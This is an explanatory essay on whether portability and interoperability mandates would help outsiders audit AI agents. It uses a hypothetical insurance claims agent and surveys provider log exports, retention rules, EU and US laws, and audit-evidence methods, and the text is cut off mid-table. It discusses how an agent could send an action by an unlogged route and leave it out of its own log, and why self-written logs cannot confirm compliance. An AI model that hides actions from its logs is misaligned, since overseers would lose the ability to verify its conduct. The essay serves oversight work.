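# Would interoperability and log portability mandates strengthen independent oversight of AI systems?

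## What would a portability or interoperability mandate require, and whose oversight would it serve?

A portability mandate is a law that requires a company to let data leave its service, and an interoperability mandate requires it to let other services connect. Such rules let telephone customers keep their number when they change carrier, and they require banks in the European Union to share account data with another firm when the account holder asks. Those rules were meant to help people switch providers and control their own data, but similar rules for AI could also serve oversight. The company that runs an AI system usually holds the records of what the system did, and outsiders have to ask to see them. A mandate would create a legal right to see them, and how useful that right is would depend on who holds it and what it covers.

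### An insurer and its claims agent

Suppose an insurer buys an AI system to settle household claims. The system reads the claim form and photographs, checks the policy, and then either orders a payment or sends a refusal letter. After an update, it starts applying the exclusion for gradual damage too broadly, and for two months nobody notices that it is rejecting burst-pipe claims the insurer should pay.

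The provider is the company that built and runs the system. The insurer is the customer, or "deployer" in EU law. An auditor is a person or organisation outside the provider that checks claims about the system, such as a hired firm, an accredited body or a university researcher. A regulator is a public authority with the legal power to demand information and impose penalties. The householder with the burst pipe has no contract with the provider and very likely does not know its name.

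The system is an agent that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, email or a payment service. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats how agentic a system is as a matter of degree. A program that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no human approval in between is highly agentic, while one that only scores an application for a human to decide is hardly agentic, and an ordinary audit of the model is enough for it.

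A log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, including its inputs, tool calls, outputs and any approvals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a sample entry for an agent that sends email. The entry holds the tool's name, the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment, the user the agent acted for, the permission it relied on and the time to the second. A transcript is the full text of one run and may include the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to record that reasoning too, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved documents influenced its decisions. With such a record, an insurer could learn which clause of a policy led an agent to refuse a claim.

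Evaluation data, by contrast, are the records of how a system was tested. If the provider advertised that its agent decides 97 percent of test claims correctly, the evaluation data would be the test claims, the agent's answers, the scores and the settings used in the test.

### Export, continuous transfer and mandated access

Debates about mandates often conflate duties that benefit different parties. The simplest duty is to export data to the customer. In *Mapping data portability initiatives, opportunities and challenges*, written for the OECD, Reimsbach-Kounatze, Molnar and colleagues (2021) defined portability as the ability of a person or company to have a data holder transfer data about them, in a structured and machine-readable format, to themselves or to a third party they specify. The most basic form is a one-time download. Chatbot consumers already have something like this; for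 example, OpenAI lets eligible users request a copy of their data from their settings (*Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*).

A more demanding mandate would require data to flow in real time to a third party the customer names, through an application programming interface (API), a software specification that lets one system share data with another. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) sketches a version for AI in which several applications write conversations and tool logs to a hub the user chooses, under security rules modeled on those of open banking. According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*, even one-off direct transfers between AI services are still a work in progress, with few exceptions.

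Portability overlaps here with interoperability, the ability of separate systems to work together continuously through a shared interface or format. Oversight of agents may need interoperability more than switching providers does. The insurer's agent might call a photo-assessment tool from one company and a payment agent from another, each with its own log and its own clock. Somebody has to join those logs into a single trace to find out who authorised a refusal and on what basis. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing audit models assume one application and one transaction. Three separate exports would leave the insurer with three unconnected logs. A common format would help, and Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose one in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a non-binding working draft that covers messages, tool calls, reasoning traces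 and system events across vendors.

Neither duty helps an auditor who is nobody's customer. Under portability, as Reimsbach-Kounatze and colleagues stress, the person whom the data concern decides who sees them. A university group that wants to test the claims agent has no account with the provider and so no data to port. It needs mandated access, a legal duty to let a named class of outsiders inspect or test a system, whether or not any data are transferred. EU platform law already puts access for vetted researchers and portability in separate statutes. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information", and that audits should cover systems a company uses only internally. Portability cannot reach those systems, because a model with no customers generates no customer logs.

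Each duty can apply to agent logs, to evaluation data or to the model itself. Most of the examples below are hypothetical.

| | Export to the customer | Continuous transfer to a third party the customer names | Access for auditors who are nobody's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | A ChatGPT user downloads past conversations | Several AI applications write their tool logs to one hub of the user's choice | Investigators read an agent's logs after a serious incident |
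| Evaluation data | The insurer receives the test claims and scores behind an advertised accuracy figure | The provider sends fresh test results to the insurer's testing firm after every update | A university group obtains the files behind a published safety score and recomputes it |
| Model access | The insurer receives a copy of the model to run on its own computers | The insurer's testing firm keeps a live connection and submits trial claims every week | An auditor examines the model's internal activity on the provider's premises |

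The requirement in the bottom left cell is the most drastic, because the provider would have to hand over a copy of the model its business depends on. A milder duty to keep older versions available for testing would let the insurer compare the agent before and after the update.

Actual proposals cover some parts of the table more than others. The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from the US senator Mark Warner, would require log export for agents that act for individuals online. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Warner's office, such an agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user, unless the user had told it to delete them. The draft would also make online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers maintain an interface through which an independent agent can act on the user's behalf. Tech Policy Press'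 *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* treats this as a portability and interoperability requirement for agents.

For oversight, though, the records are much more useful than the interface. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) separates the right to have an agent operate one's account from the right to move data out of it. An interface that lets a shopping agent into a marketplace gives people more shopping agents to choose from, but it doesn't show anyone how the agent made its choices.

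### The evidence route and the leverage route

A mandate could improve oversight by giving outsiders more evidence. Only the provider can find the fault now, but with two months of logs in a usable format, the insurer could sort its refusals by cause and see that burst-pipe refusals jumped in the week of the update. A regulator could also compare insurers that use the same agent.

A mandate could also work through the leverage route, in which providers listen to customers because those customers can leave. Suppose the insurer complains about the update. If moving to another provider would take the insurer a year's work, its current provider can let the complaint wait. The money, time and data the insurer would lose by moving are its switching cost, and a customer is locked in when that cost is high. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists what builds up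 once a company has integrated a model: workflows, fine-tuning pipelines (which adapt the model to the company's own material), prompt libraries and downstream tools. The UK government's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that consumers may find it hard to move their preferences or an agent's "memory" of them, and it calls portability "a structural condition for dynamic markets".

The two routes depend on each other. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) observes that safety rankings matter only if people can act on them, and a user who would lose years of context by switching may well stay with the less safe chatbot. Customers who are free to leave also need a way to tell careful providers from careless ones. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to provide that information and so let competition reward real safety work. Burnat and Davidson reach a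 similar conclusion in a formal model, where audit rights directly expose a provider to enforcement and portability works indirectly, through customers who find monitoring worthwhile.

Both routes can fail, for different reasons. The evidence route depends on the reliability of the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary that could not have altered it undetected. Logs under the provider's control score 1, because a misbehaving agent could not alter them undetected but the provider could. A right to receive such a log promptly and in a tidy format does not raise its grade.

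A more awkward weakness of the leverage route is that it relies on the customer, here the insurer, wanting the right thing. Each wrongly rejected claim saves the insurer money. It still has reasons to avoid these errors, such as lawsuits, its regulator and its reputation, but they are weaker where claimants rarely appeal. A mandate that strengthens the insurer's position against the provider therefore protects the householder only to the extent that their interests align, and where they conflict, someone other than the insurer has to be able to examine the logs.

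In its work on competition, the OECD found that portability measures with another objective, such as data protection, may do little for competition unless they are designed to promote it. The same is probably true of oversight. A user switching chatbots needs conversation histories and stored preferences, while an auditor checking an agent needs tool calls, version numbers and approvals. A law that covers only what the user needs could make switching easy but leave the burst-pipe fault as hard to find as before.

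### What the insurer, the auditor and the claimant would need to see

The insurer needs the log of every claim in the affected period, including accepted claims, because a count of refusals means little without the total. Each entry has to show what the agent read, which tools it called, which version of the model was running, what it decided and whether a person approved. The insurer needs the version to find out who is at fault, since its own staff may have changed the agent's instructions in the same week that the model changed.

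The insurer's auditor needs more, and from more than one source. Suppose the insurer has told its regulator that a person reviews every refusal. Under Zhao's method, the auditor settles four things before examining any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, which records would decide the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One authenticated refusal without a review then disproves the insurer's statement, provided that the record of reviews is complete. To confirm the statement, the auditor must know that the log includes every refusal. The agent's own log cannot establish this, but the insurer's mailing system can if every refusal letter passes through it. The customer therefore holds part of the evidence, and a duty on the provider alone would not cover it.

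The auditor would also want the evaluation data, to see whether the claims used to calculate the advertised accuracy figure included any for burst pipes. It would need access to the model too, to run the rejected claims through the old and new versions and compare the answers.

The claimant needs much less: the facts the agent relied on in their case, the clause it applied, and whether a person reviewed the decision. General statistics about the agent's accuracy would not explain that decision. Lending offers the nearest parallel, because US creditors that use AI must give a rejected applicant reasons that reflect the factors they actually relied on. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in a working deployment in regulated finance, no agent framework produced a record of each decision that could meet this duty unless engineers built extra systems on top. Most frameworks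 log enough for debugging. If the same holds for insurance, a duty to export existing logs would not give the claimant an explanation, so a mandate would have to specify what the log must contain as well as who may have it.

### Openings for overseers and openings for thieves

The main objection is that thieves could also exploit any new access given to overseers. The insurer's logs would hold names, addresses, bank details and photographs of the insides of people's homes. Reimsbach-Kounatze and colleagues accept that transferring data outside the original holder's control can raise security and privacy risks, and a later policy note, the OECD's *The impact of data portability on user empowerment, innovation, and competition*, adds that the risk can grow when data go to multiple destinations. The model is also worth stealing, and someone with generous access could try distillation, which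 means training a second model on the first one's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

Each duty carries a different risk. An export creates another copy of the data, whose safety depends on the customer's own security. Continuous transfer keeps a connection open, so the recipient's honesty matters as much as the connection's security. Warner's draft cites the app that gathered Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica, and it would admit only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Mandated access can leave the data where they are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team view the most sensitive material on the provider's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. But mandated access also brings outsiders closer to the model's inner workings than the other duties do.

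Providers have reason to stress these risks, though some are real. Zhang and Xu note that the same technical restriction can protect users and shut out competitors, which makes a refusal on security grounds hard to judge from outside. They propose a certification system in which agents that meet a verifiable standard gain a protected right of entry and platforms may turn away those that fail. Warner's draft would require a platform that refuses an agent on security or privacy grounds to publish its reasons and give the agent's provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal to the Commission.

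## What can customers and auditors obtain from AI providers today, by contract and by law?

What the insurer could learn about its claims agent today depends mainly on how it bought the agent. Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses in two main forms. Under a Claude Enterprise plan, employees use ready-made apps. With an API account, the customer's own software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Enterprise customers can later retrieve far more from Anthropic than API customers can.

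### What business customers can export

Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an interface through which a customer's legal or security staff can collect records automatically. The basic part, the Activity Feed, lists events such as sign-ins, new chats, file uploads and changed settings. Enterprise customers also get the content of chats and files, and transcripts of sessions with agents such as Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, which does office tasks.

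A claims agent would most likely run through an API account, and according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the Compliance API returns no prompts or model responses for that kind of work. The insurer therefore couldn't find out from Anthropic afterwards what the agent had read about a particular burst pipe. Still, the software's developer can log every prompt and answer, because software that calls a model through an API sends the prompts and receives the answers itself. If the insurer's engineers wrote the software, the insurer already has the record, if they kept one. If the insurer bought the agent from a software company, that company has the record, and whether the insurer may see it depends on their contract.

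Anthropic can also host the agent through its Claude Managed Agents service. The service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

Even the fullest of these records, the Claude Enterprise transcript, is incomplete. It contains the user's prompts, the model's text answers, and its tool calls and their results. By default it cuts each tool call and each text result to 10,000 bytes, though the customer can request a limit about a hundred times as large. It omits the model's reasoning, images and tool definitions. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* adds that transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines also omit the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions to the model.

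With such a transcript, the insurer could check which policy clause the agent looked up, but it could not see the photographs the agent assessed. For a session on an employee's machine, it also could not see whether someone had reworded the standing instructions in the week of the update. The session details that Anthropic lists include the owner, organisation, product and times, but not the model version, which the insurer needs.

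Showing that an export is complete also takes the customer some work, because Anthropic's interface supplies neither a total record count nor a checksum, a short code that reveals missing or altered data. Anthropic advises customers to note where each export began and ended, count the records and store a digital fingerprint of each one. Those steps document what the customer received, but they can't prove that Anthropic recorded everything.

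The Compliance API records activity only after the customer switches it on, and Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity. An administrator of a standalone API account can switch it off again. The feed then shows who did so and when, but events that occur while it is off are lost. An insurer that switched it on only after the burst-pipe complaints arrived would find nothing in the feed for the two months that mattered.

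Anthropic lists an event type for access to customer data by its own employees. For customers enrolled in its Access Transparency programme, Anthropic records these events even while the rest of the feed is off, so these customers can monitor the provider's access to their data.

Anthropic's agent products can also stream events as they happen, so customers don't have to wait for an export. The events go to a collector the customer runs, using OpenTelemetry, a common open format for such data. Another feature, inference hooks, sends each prompt to the customer's own security server, which can block it before it reaches the model. These tools come close to the continuous transfer that a mandate might require, but a provider that offers them voluntarily can change or withdraw them.

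OpenAI has a comparable service. A December 2025 update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced log files, which OpenAI calls immutable, that customers can collect within minutes of the events. Microsoft's Purview and Google's Vault are similar tools that let administrators search employees' conversations with Copilot and Gemini, respectively. Consumers mostly have only the one-time download.

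When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the records instead of the customer or the developer. Amazon is the data processor for Claude on Bedrock, and Google is for the version of Claude it manages, each under its own retention terms. On Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic is the data processor. An auditor therefore has to find out first which company holds the records.

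An auditor can use these interfaces only if a customer gives it access. Anthropic has separate permissions for reading and deleting content, so the insurer could create a read-only key for its auditor, and the feed would record each use. The auditor would see only the insurer's data, and the export does not include evaluation data.

The auditor could also test the agent by submitting trial claims through the insurer's account and recording the answers. But providers' usage rules generally forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so an auditor needs permission before testing those safeguards.

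### How long records last, and what zero retention deletes

Anthropic keeps the Activity Feed for six years. Transcripts from employees' machines also last six years by default, but the customer can set a shorter period. The shorter period applies immediately, and lengthening it later does not restore expired transcripts. Chats last indefinitely unless the customer's policy or a user removes them. When a user deletes a chat, the interface still lists it with the deletion date, but the content is gone. Anthropic also offers a simpler download of audit logs, which covers the past 180 days and identifies chats but omits their titles and text.

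These settings give the customer control of the evidence. That protects confidential data, but it can make it harder for an outside investigator to examine the customer's own conduct. A regulator who opened an inquiry into the insurer a year later would depend on records the insurer had been free to delete.

Under a zero data retention arrangement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, except when a feature needs storage, the law requires it, or Anthropic's automated safety systems flag the content. It may keep flagged content for up to two years. It has also kept the scores those systems assign to flagged chats for up to seven years, so the scores can remain after the chats are deleted. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content excluded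 from these logs.

In 2026 the two companies took opposite views of whether zero retention is safe for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30 days' retention, starting 9 June, for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic says some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers can't alter. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports, citing Anthropic's own risk report, that the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put some of its business at risk.

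OpenAI kept zero retention and proposed to detect misuse with a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The text stays on the customer's computers, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. The Next Web reports that customers investigate alerts themselves and can hand material over voluntarily. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting.

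Both arrangements concern how a provider monitors its customers, and neither gives an auditor or claimant anything. They do affect what a mandate could achieve, because a provider cannot export logs it has deleted. A law written for oversight would therefore also have to set a retention period, and either override promises of zero retention or require customers to keep the records. Anthropic's change shows that a provider can restrict zero retention when it considers the risk serious enough, although in this case the provider itself wanted the data.

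### The EU AI Act: a duty to log, with few rights to read

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation.

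Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that match faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Article doesn't list specific contents, even obvious ones such as an agent's tool calls and approvals.

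Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the customer, as deployer, must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider that runs an agent under zero retention may have no such logs, in which case the duty falls mainly on the deployer. Six months would be long enough for the insurer, which found its fault after two months, but a claimant who took a year to find a lawyer might discover that the log had been deleted.

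Few outsiders can demand these logs. Under Article 21, a competent authority (a public body that enforces the Act) can obtain logs under the provider's control by making a reasoned request. Article 13 requires the provider to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. This helps customers use the records from their own copy of the system, but it doesn't oblige the provider to share the records it holds. The Act gives independent auditors and researchers no right to request logs. Under Article 86, a person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This would be useful to a claimant, who would still be getting an explanation from the company that refused the claim rather than the record itself.

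The insurer's agent probably falls outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the settlement of household claims. A home insurer might therefore not have to keep logs when its agent refuses to pay for a flooded kitchen, although a life insurer would have to if it used an agent to set premiums.

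Even for covered systems, the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, what a European customer gets depends on its contract and on the EU Data Act.

### What the Data Act lets a departing customer take

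The Data Act has applied since September 2025. Its switching rules were written for cloud computing, but they cover "data processing services", a category broad enough that it probably includes an agent sold as a standard online service. The rules benefit business customers, whereas the data-portability right in Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation belongs to individuals, and the Digital Markets Act binds only designated large platforms.

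A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, the provider may not charge for switching.

The contract must let the customer take all "exportable data", which Article 2(38) defines as the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates directly or indirectly, alone or jointly with the provider. The definition excludes anything protected by the intellectual property rights of the provider or a third party, and anything that is a trade secret of either.

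Most of the claims agent's log seems to fit the definition. The claim forms, photographs and policy documents are input, and the refusal letters and payment orders are output. Times, user names, tool calls and approvals are metadata that the insurer's use helped to generate, so the insurer has a good case for including them. The same argument covers a record of which model version handled each claim, since a version number reveals very little about how the model works.

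It is less clear whether the definition covers the agent's reasoning. The insurer's use produced it, so it appears to meet the first half of the definition, but a provider could argue that it reveals how the model works and is therefore a trade secret. The provider could make a similar, and probably stronger, argument about hidden instructions it wrote itself and the scores of its safety systems. The insurer cannot obtain model weights. It generally cannot obtain evaluation data either, because the provider's tests generated them, not the insurer's use of the agent.

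The Act limits the trade-secret exclusion. The contract must list every category of data about the service's internal functioning that the provider intends to withhold, and withholding this data must not impede or delay the switch. An insurer can therefore check before signing whether tool calls or reasoning are on the list. If they are, it can negotiate while it can still choose another provider, or at least know which data its auditor will not have.

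The main weakness for oversight is timing. The right is designed for customers who are leaving a provider, but the insurer may want the logs to decide whether to leave. Article 34 extends parts of the regime to customers who use two services in parallel. If the insurer's testing firm ran its checks as a cloud service, the insurer might be able to have the logs sent there while keeping its agent, though that would stretch a provision meant to help companies combine cloud services. The Act also does not require a provider to create logs or to keep them for a set time before the customer asks to leave.

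### The AI AGENT Act: access to platforms, and records for users

US proposals start with consumers. Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, about three weeks after releasing his discussion draft, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill's main purpose is to open large platforms to agents that users choose. It would open up AI providers too, but less fully.

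The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give each user of a large platform the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to manage their online interactions, purchases, posts and account settings. The platform would have to offer an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and publish any fees. If the platform gives its own agent access, it would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access. It would not have to disclose its source code.

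The draft's definition of a platform provider expressly includes companies that offer AI services. A chatbot with enough US users to count as a large platform would therefore have to admit other companies' agents. One of those agents could perhaps copy a user's past conversations, since the user can see them. But the draft gives agents no more access than the user has, so it would not give them logs that the AI provider doesn't show the user.

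The clause most relevant to oversight requires agents to keep real-time records for their users, and no contract can waive this duty. If an agent books an expensive hotel that its user never wanted, the user can ask what the agent did.

However, the records clause covers the agent's actions without mentioning the information the agent relied on or the version of the model. It sets no minimum retention period and no format. A user could pass the records to an auditor, but the auditor could not request them independently. The draft does direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for auditable records of agents' actions, which could fill some of these gaps.

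Another clause, which comes closer to outside checking, would let the Federal Trade Commission recognise independent certification bodies that periodically assess agents against published standards. A body would be ineligible if a single agent provider or platform owned it, controlled it or supplied most of its revenue. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties unless the Commission or an opponent showed otherwise. The Commission could also let agent providers register by attesting to their own compliance, so independent assessment would be optional.

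Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, finds the same main parts in the bill as introduced: delegation, interoperable access, duties on agents and registration with the Commission. It also notes that the bill does not allocate losses when an agent acts without authority, and does not cover an agent that operates the user's browser as if it were the user. Many shopping agents could work that way and never use the new interface. If such an agent fell outside the definition as a result, its user would have no right to the records.

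The bill would not help the insurer, because the insurer's claims agent acts for a company that settles claims, not for a user who has authorised it to deal with a large platform. The householder couldn't use the records clause either, because the agent does not act for them.

As of late July, S. 5051 was pending in the Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, leaving room for broader state rules on AI data.

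### California and Kentucky: chat histories for individuals

California's AB 2169 and Kentucky's HB 559 would have directly required AI providers to make users' conversations with AI portable, extending the idea behind social media portability.

AB 2169 would have let consumers request their personal information and "contextual data" and receive them within five business days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2169* (2026) defines contextual data to include prompts, conversation histories, files, preferences, metadata and anything the model generated or inferred from the interactions, but not trade secrets. The bill expressly let social media companies withhold their inferences about a user, but AI providers would have had to rely on the trade-secret exclusion to do so.

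A second clause required a live interface through which users could send contextual data to other AI models. Users could have given any third party access to their social media data, but for AI data the clause mentions only other models. A rival chatbot could have received the AI data continuously, while an auditor would have had to wait for a user to download the data and pass them on.

The bill would also have required a business using another company's model to forward a consumer's request to the model's supplier. The amended bill calls this supplier the "deployer", which is the EU's word for the customer. The householder with the burst pipe might have been able to make such a request, if the claims process counted as a service to her and her form as an interaction with the model. The insurer itself would have gained nothing, because the right belonged to individual Californians.

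The committee's analysis said it was unclear how AI models could be made interoperable and suggested removing them from the bill. It also recorded amendments that limited the interface duties to what is technically feasible. Business groups objected that a public interface for extracting user data would raise the risk of breaches. The bill's sponsor, Project Liberty, replied that its open protocol already worked at scale. However, that protocol was for social networks, and Project Liberty, as its developer, had an interest in such rules being adopted.

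AB 2169 lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November. A committee had held the bill under submission on 14 May, meaning the committee did not send it forward (CalMatters, *AB 2169*, 2026).

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026) also set a deadline of five business days and required an interface to other AI systems, but the bill was narrower. Its definition of contextual data included prompts, conversation histories, files, preferences and metadata, and did not mention the model's inferences. That would have made it harder to claim access to an agent's intermediate conclusions, such as a finding that the damage to a kitchen was gradual.

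In a more basic drafting flaw, HB 559 gave "users" rights against AI providers but defined a "user" as an individual in Kentucky who uses a social media service. Read literally, that definition would have left someone who used a chatbot but no social media with no right to their chatbot data. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill, after giving 30 days' notice and a chance to put things right. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 559* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to a House committee on 11 February, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in April.

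Utah has passed a related law, but it would be unwise to count it as an example of AI portability because its scope is unclear. The California committee describes it as covering contextual data and transfers between AI models, while the official summary of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which revised the law, refers only to social media data. The committee gives July 2027 as the revised starting date.

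### Where the duties leave gaps

The existing rules and proposals give the insurer some of its own data and public authorities some logs. Under these measures, independent auditors get data or logs only if a customer or user passes them on. Separate audit laws deal with access to models, but none of the measures discussed here gives customers or independent auditors a right to evaluation data.

| Duty | What it covers | Who can obtain it | Status in December 2026 |
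|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' contracts | Activity records and, for some business customers, prompts, answers and tool calls | The customer, and an auditor the customer lets in | Available now; terms vary and can change |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, normally kept for at least six months | Competent authorities, on a reasoned request | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
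| EU Data Act, switching rules | Input, output and metadata, without trade secrets | A business or individual customer that switches or, in part, uses two services | In force |
| AI AGENT Act, platform access | Functions and data that the user can already reach | A registered agent the user appoints | Introduced; referred to Senate committee |
| AI AGENT Act, agent records | Actions an agent took for a user | That user | Introduced; referred to Senate committee |
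| California AB 2169 | Prompts, histories, metadata and inferred data, without trade secrets | Individual consumers and AI models they choose | Lapsed |
| Kentucky HB 559 | Prompts, histories and metadata, without trade secrets | Individual social media users and AI systems they choose | Lapsed |
| No duty in these measures | Evaluation data behind a provider's claims | Customers and independent auditors would need a new right | Gap |
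| No duty in these measures | Agent logs, without the customer's consent | Independent auditors would need a new right | Gap |

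## What must an agent's log contain before an outsider can rely on it?

An insurer that obtains its claims agent's log can use it to answer some questions but not others. A few records might show whether a person reviewed every refusal in March, but no record could settle whether the agent is "safe". Before testing a claim, the insurer's auditor has to settle the policy version, the scope, which records are obtainable and who writes them, and the decision rule. Zhao calls a claim auditable once these four things are in place. Financial auditors similarly check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept an engagement. Settling the rule early also stops an operator from picking the month or policy version that makes its results look best.

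A claim that an agent followed a policy is "contradicted" if authenticated records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so an operator could comply with it and still leave an auditor unable to decide the claim.

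### An email agent in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with a firm whose agent reads one folder, summarises documents and emails them. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

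In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address and that an approval step exists. It contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

State B adds the three logs for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged sending the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and a matching fingerprint. This email complied with the policy. Verifying the claim still requires the same match for every other delivery in March.

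State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, shows no grant of permission for the email. This one email contradicts the claim because the permission the policy requires does not exist. The user may still have meant to send the file.

In state D the agent's log again records no grant, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the auditor cannot report a violation, and the email stays undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

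An agent's log can be signed and pass every integrity check, yet list three emails with attachments when the email gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. An outsider can't tell who sent the fourth email without another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's record of which program connected to it.

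### Why a clean log cannot confirm a claim

One email sent without a valid grant was enough to contradict the firm's statement, but no number of good entries in the agent's log could support it. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only that log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the rule can only return "undecidable". If a gateway recorded *c*, its log would differ between the two histories.

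From this argument follow three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent:

- The evidence must rule out unrecorded actions, usually through a record that the audited party does not write.
- Where the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that the approval covered the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient.
- The auditor must test completeness (whether the log holds every event) separately from integrity (whether anyone has altered the entries it holds).

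These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a gateway log is of little use if the agent can send mail by another route.

The log also needs a reliable record of human approval. Suppose the claims agent writes "approved by Smith" beside each refusal. The auditor would have to trust the agent's own entry, which doesn't show which clause or letter Smith approved. If a separate server linked the approval to the claim number, the clause and the letter's text, the auditor could check that the agent had sent what Smith approved. The record still wouldn't show whether Smith had understood it. Asking Smith to approve each action separately may make understanding less likely, because people start to click through, so Zhao prefers approval of defined batches.

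### What a hash chain exposes

Providers often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, and most of these rest on hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing one letter produces a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes such a chain for agents, using the formula

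prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and the software first puts each record into a fixed layout, so that everyone hashes the same bytes. The chain below covers one burst-pipe claim. Its fingerprints are invented and cut to four characters; Sharif's have 64.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
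| 1 | 09:00, opens claim 4417 | none | a3f1 |
| 2 | 09:02, applies the gradual-damage exclusion | a3f1 | 7c20 |
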